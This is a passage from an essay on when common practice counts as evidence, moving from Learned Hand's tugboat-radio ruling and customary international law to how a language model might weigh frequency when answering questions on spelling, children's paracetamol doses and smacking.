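A trade could lag in adopting radios because the tug owner had to pay for the radio, while much of the loss from a sunken barge fell on the owners of the barge and the coal.

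Custom still counted as evidence. Four other tows had taken shelter that day, and Hand treated their masters' decisions as the opinion of impartial experts. But the decisions were not independent. One master went in first and the others followed, partly because he had, although the two who testified had also received a forecast.

A critic of the ruling could say that judges know less about towing than tug owners do, and that they decide with hindsight. This is a reason to give custom a lot of weight, and American courts have traditionally given it more when the defendant is a doctor. But a court that always accepted custom would let a careless trade set its own standard. Hand didn't need to overrule a custom in this case, because some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no settled custom.

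In international law, a general practice creates an obligation only if states also accept it as law, according to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018). Nearly all governments put out a red carpet for a visiting president, but they do so from courtesy, and a president who gets no carpet has no legal complaint. They also refrain from arresting the president, and they regard this as a legal duty.

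In customary international law, lawyers have to establish a practice and its acceptance as law separately, so they can't prove a duty by listing more instances of the practice. The practice must also be widespread, representative and consistent. Silence can be evidence that a state accepts a rule, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it. A state that objected clearly and persistently while a rule was forming is generally not bound by it.

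Few inferences from text would pass these tests. A corpus may contain no complaints about a custom because the people who disliked it were afraid to complain or had nowhere to do so. Even acceptance may not show that a practice is right. States long accepted conquest as a lawful way to gain territory, which made it law among them but not fair to the people they conquered.

### Four questions and three queries

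These arguments suggest four questions to ask whenever someone appeals to what most people do:

- Whose practice is it?
- Are the cases independent?
- Would most of these people get this kind of question right?
- Who bears the cost if they are wrong?

How sure one needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adjusts the number of votes a panel requires when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. In the biscuit recipe example, even a 90% chance that no child was allergic was too low to justify adding nuts.

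Suppose a user asks whether to write "accommodate" or "accomodate". The relevant practice is that of editors and dictionary makers, who use the double m. They have copied it from one another for generations, but their agreement still makes it correct because spelling is a convention. A mistake would only slightly embarrass the user, so the assistant can safely answer from frequency.

A parent might ask a language model how much paracetamol to give a six-year-old. If most text about the drug concerns adults, the most common figure will be an adult dose, which could be dangerous for a child. Even parents' posts will often leave out the child's weight or the strength of the medicine. Hundreds of pages may also copy the same leaflet, including any errors in it, such as a misplaced decimal point.

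Coyne classes dosage as a question of fact, so a developer should choose raters for their expertise and may then follow the majority. That is reasonable when the raters are pharmacists, but if ordinary raters are right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Even a long-standing medical practice can be wrong. Parents and doctors commonly gave aspirin to feverish children until studies around 1980 linked it with Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that is often fatal. An overdose can destroy a child's liver, whereas too small a dose usually means a few more hours of discomfort. The assistant should take the dose from current official guidance for the product and ask for any details that guidance requires.

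Finally, suppose a parent asks whether to smack a four-year-old who keeps hitting her brother. Most parents in many countries have smacked a child at some time, but Sweden has banned it since 1979, so what counts as common practice depends on whose practice is considered. Parents also tend to discipline children as their own parents did, so even if a million families smack their children, they have not each tested the alternatives.

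Parents might not notice if smacking didn't work, because a smacked child often stops at once, and a child at her worst is likely to calm down soon whatever anyone does. Studies link smacking with more aggression later on, though part of the link may arise because aggressive children get smacked more. Whether it is acceptable to hit a child is also partly a moral question, and a majority of parents could be wrong about it without the size of that majority revealing the mistake. If they are wrong, children are the ones harmed, and children write almost none of the training text and cannot vote. The assistant should tell the parent what the local law is, but the popularity of smacking is little reason to recommend it.

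Frequency is more useful when the parent also worries that the child is unusually violent. If many four-year-olds hit their brothers and sisters, this one probably isn't, although her parents still have to stop her.
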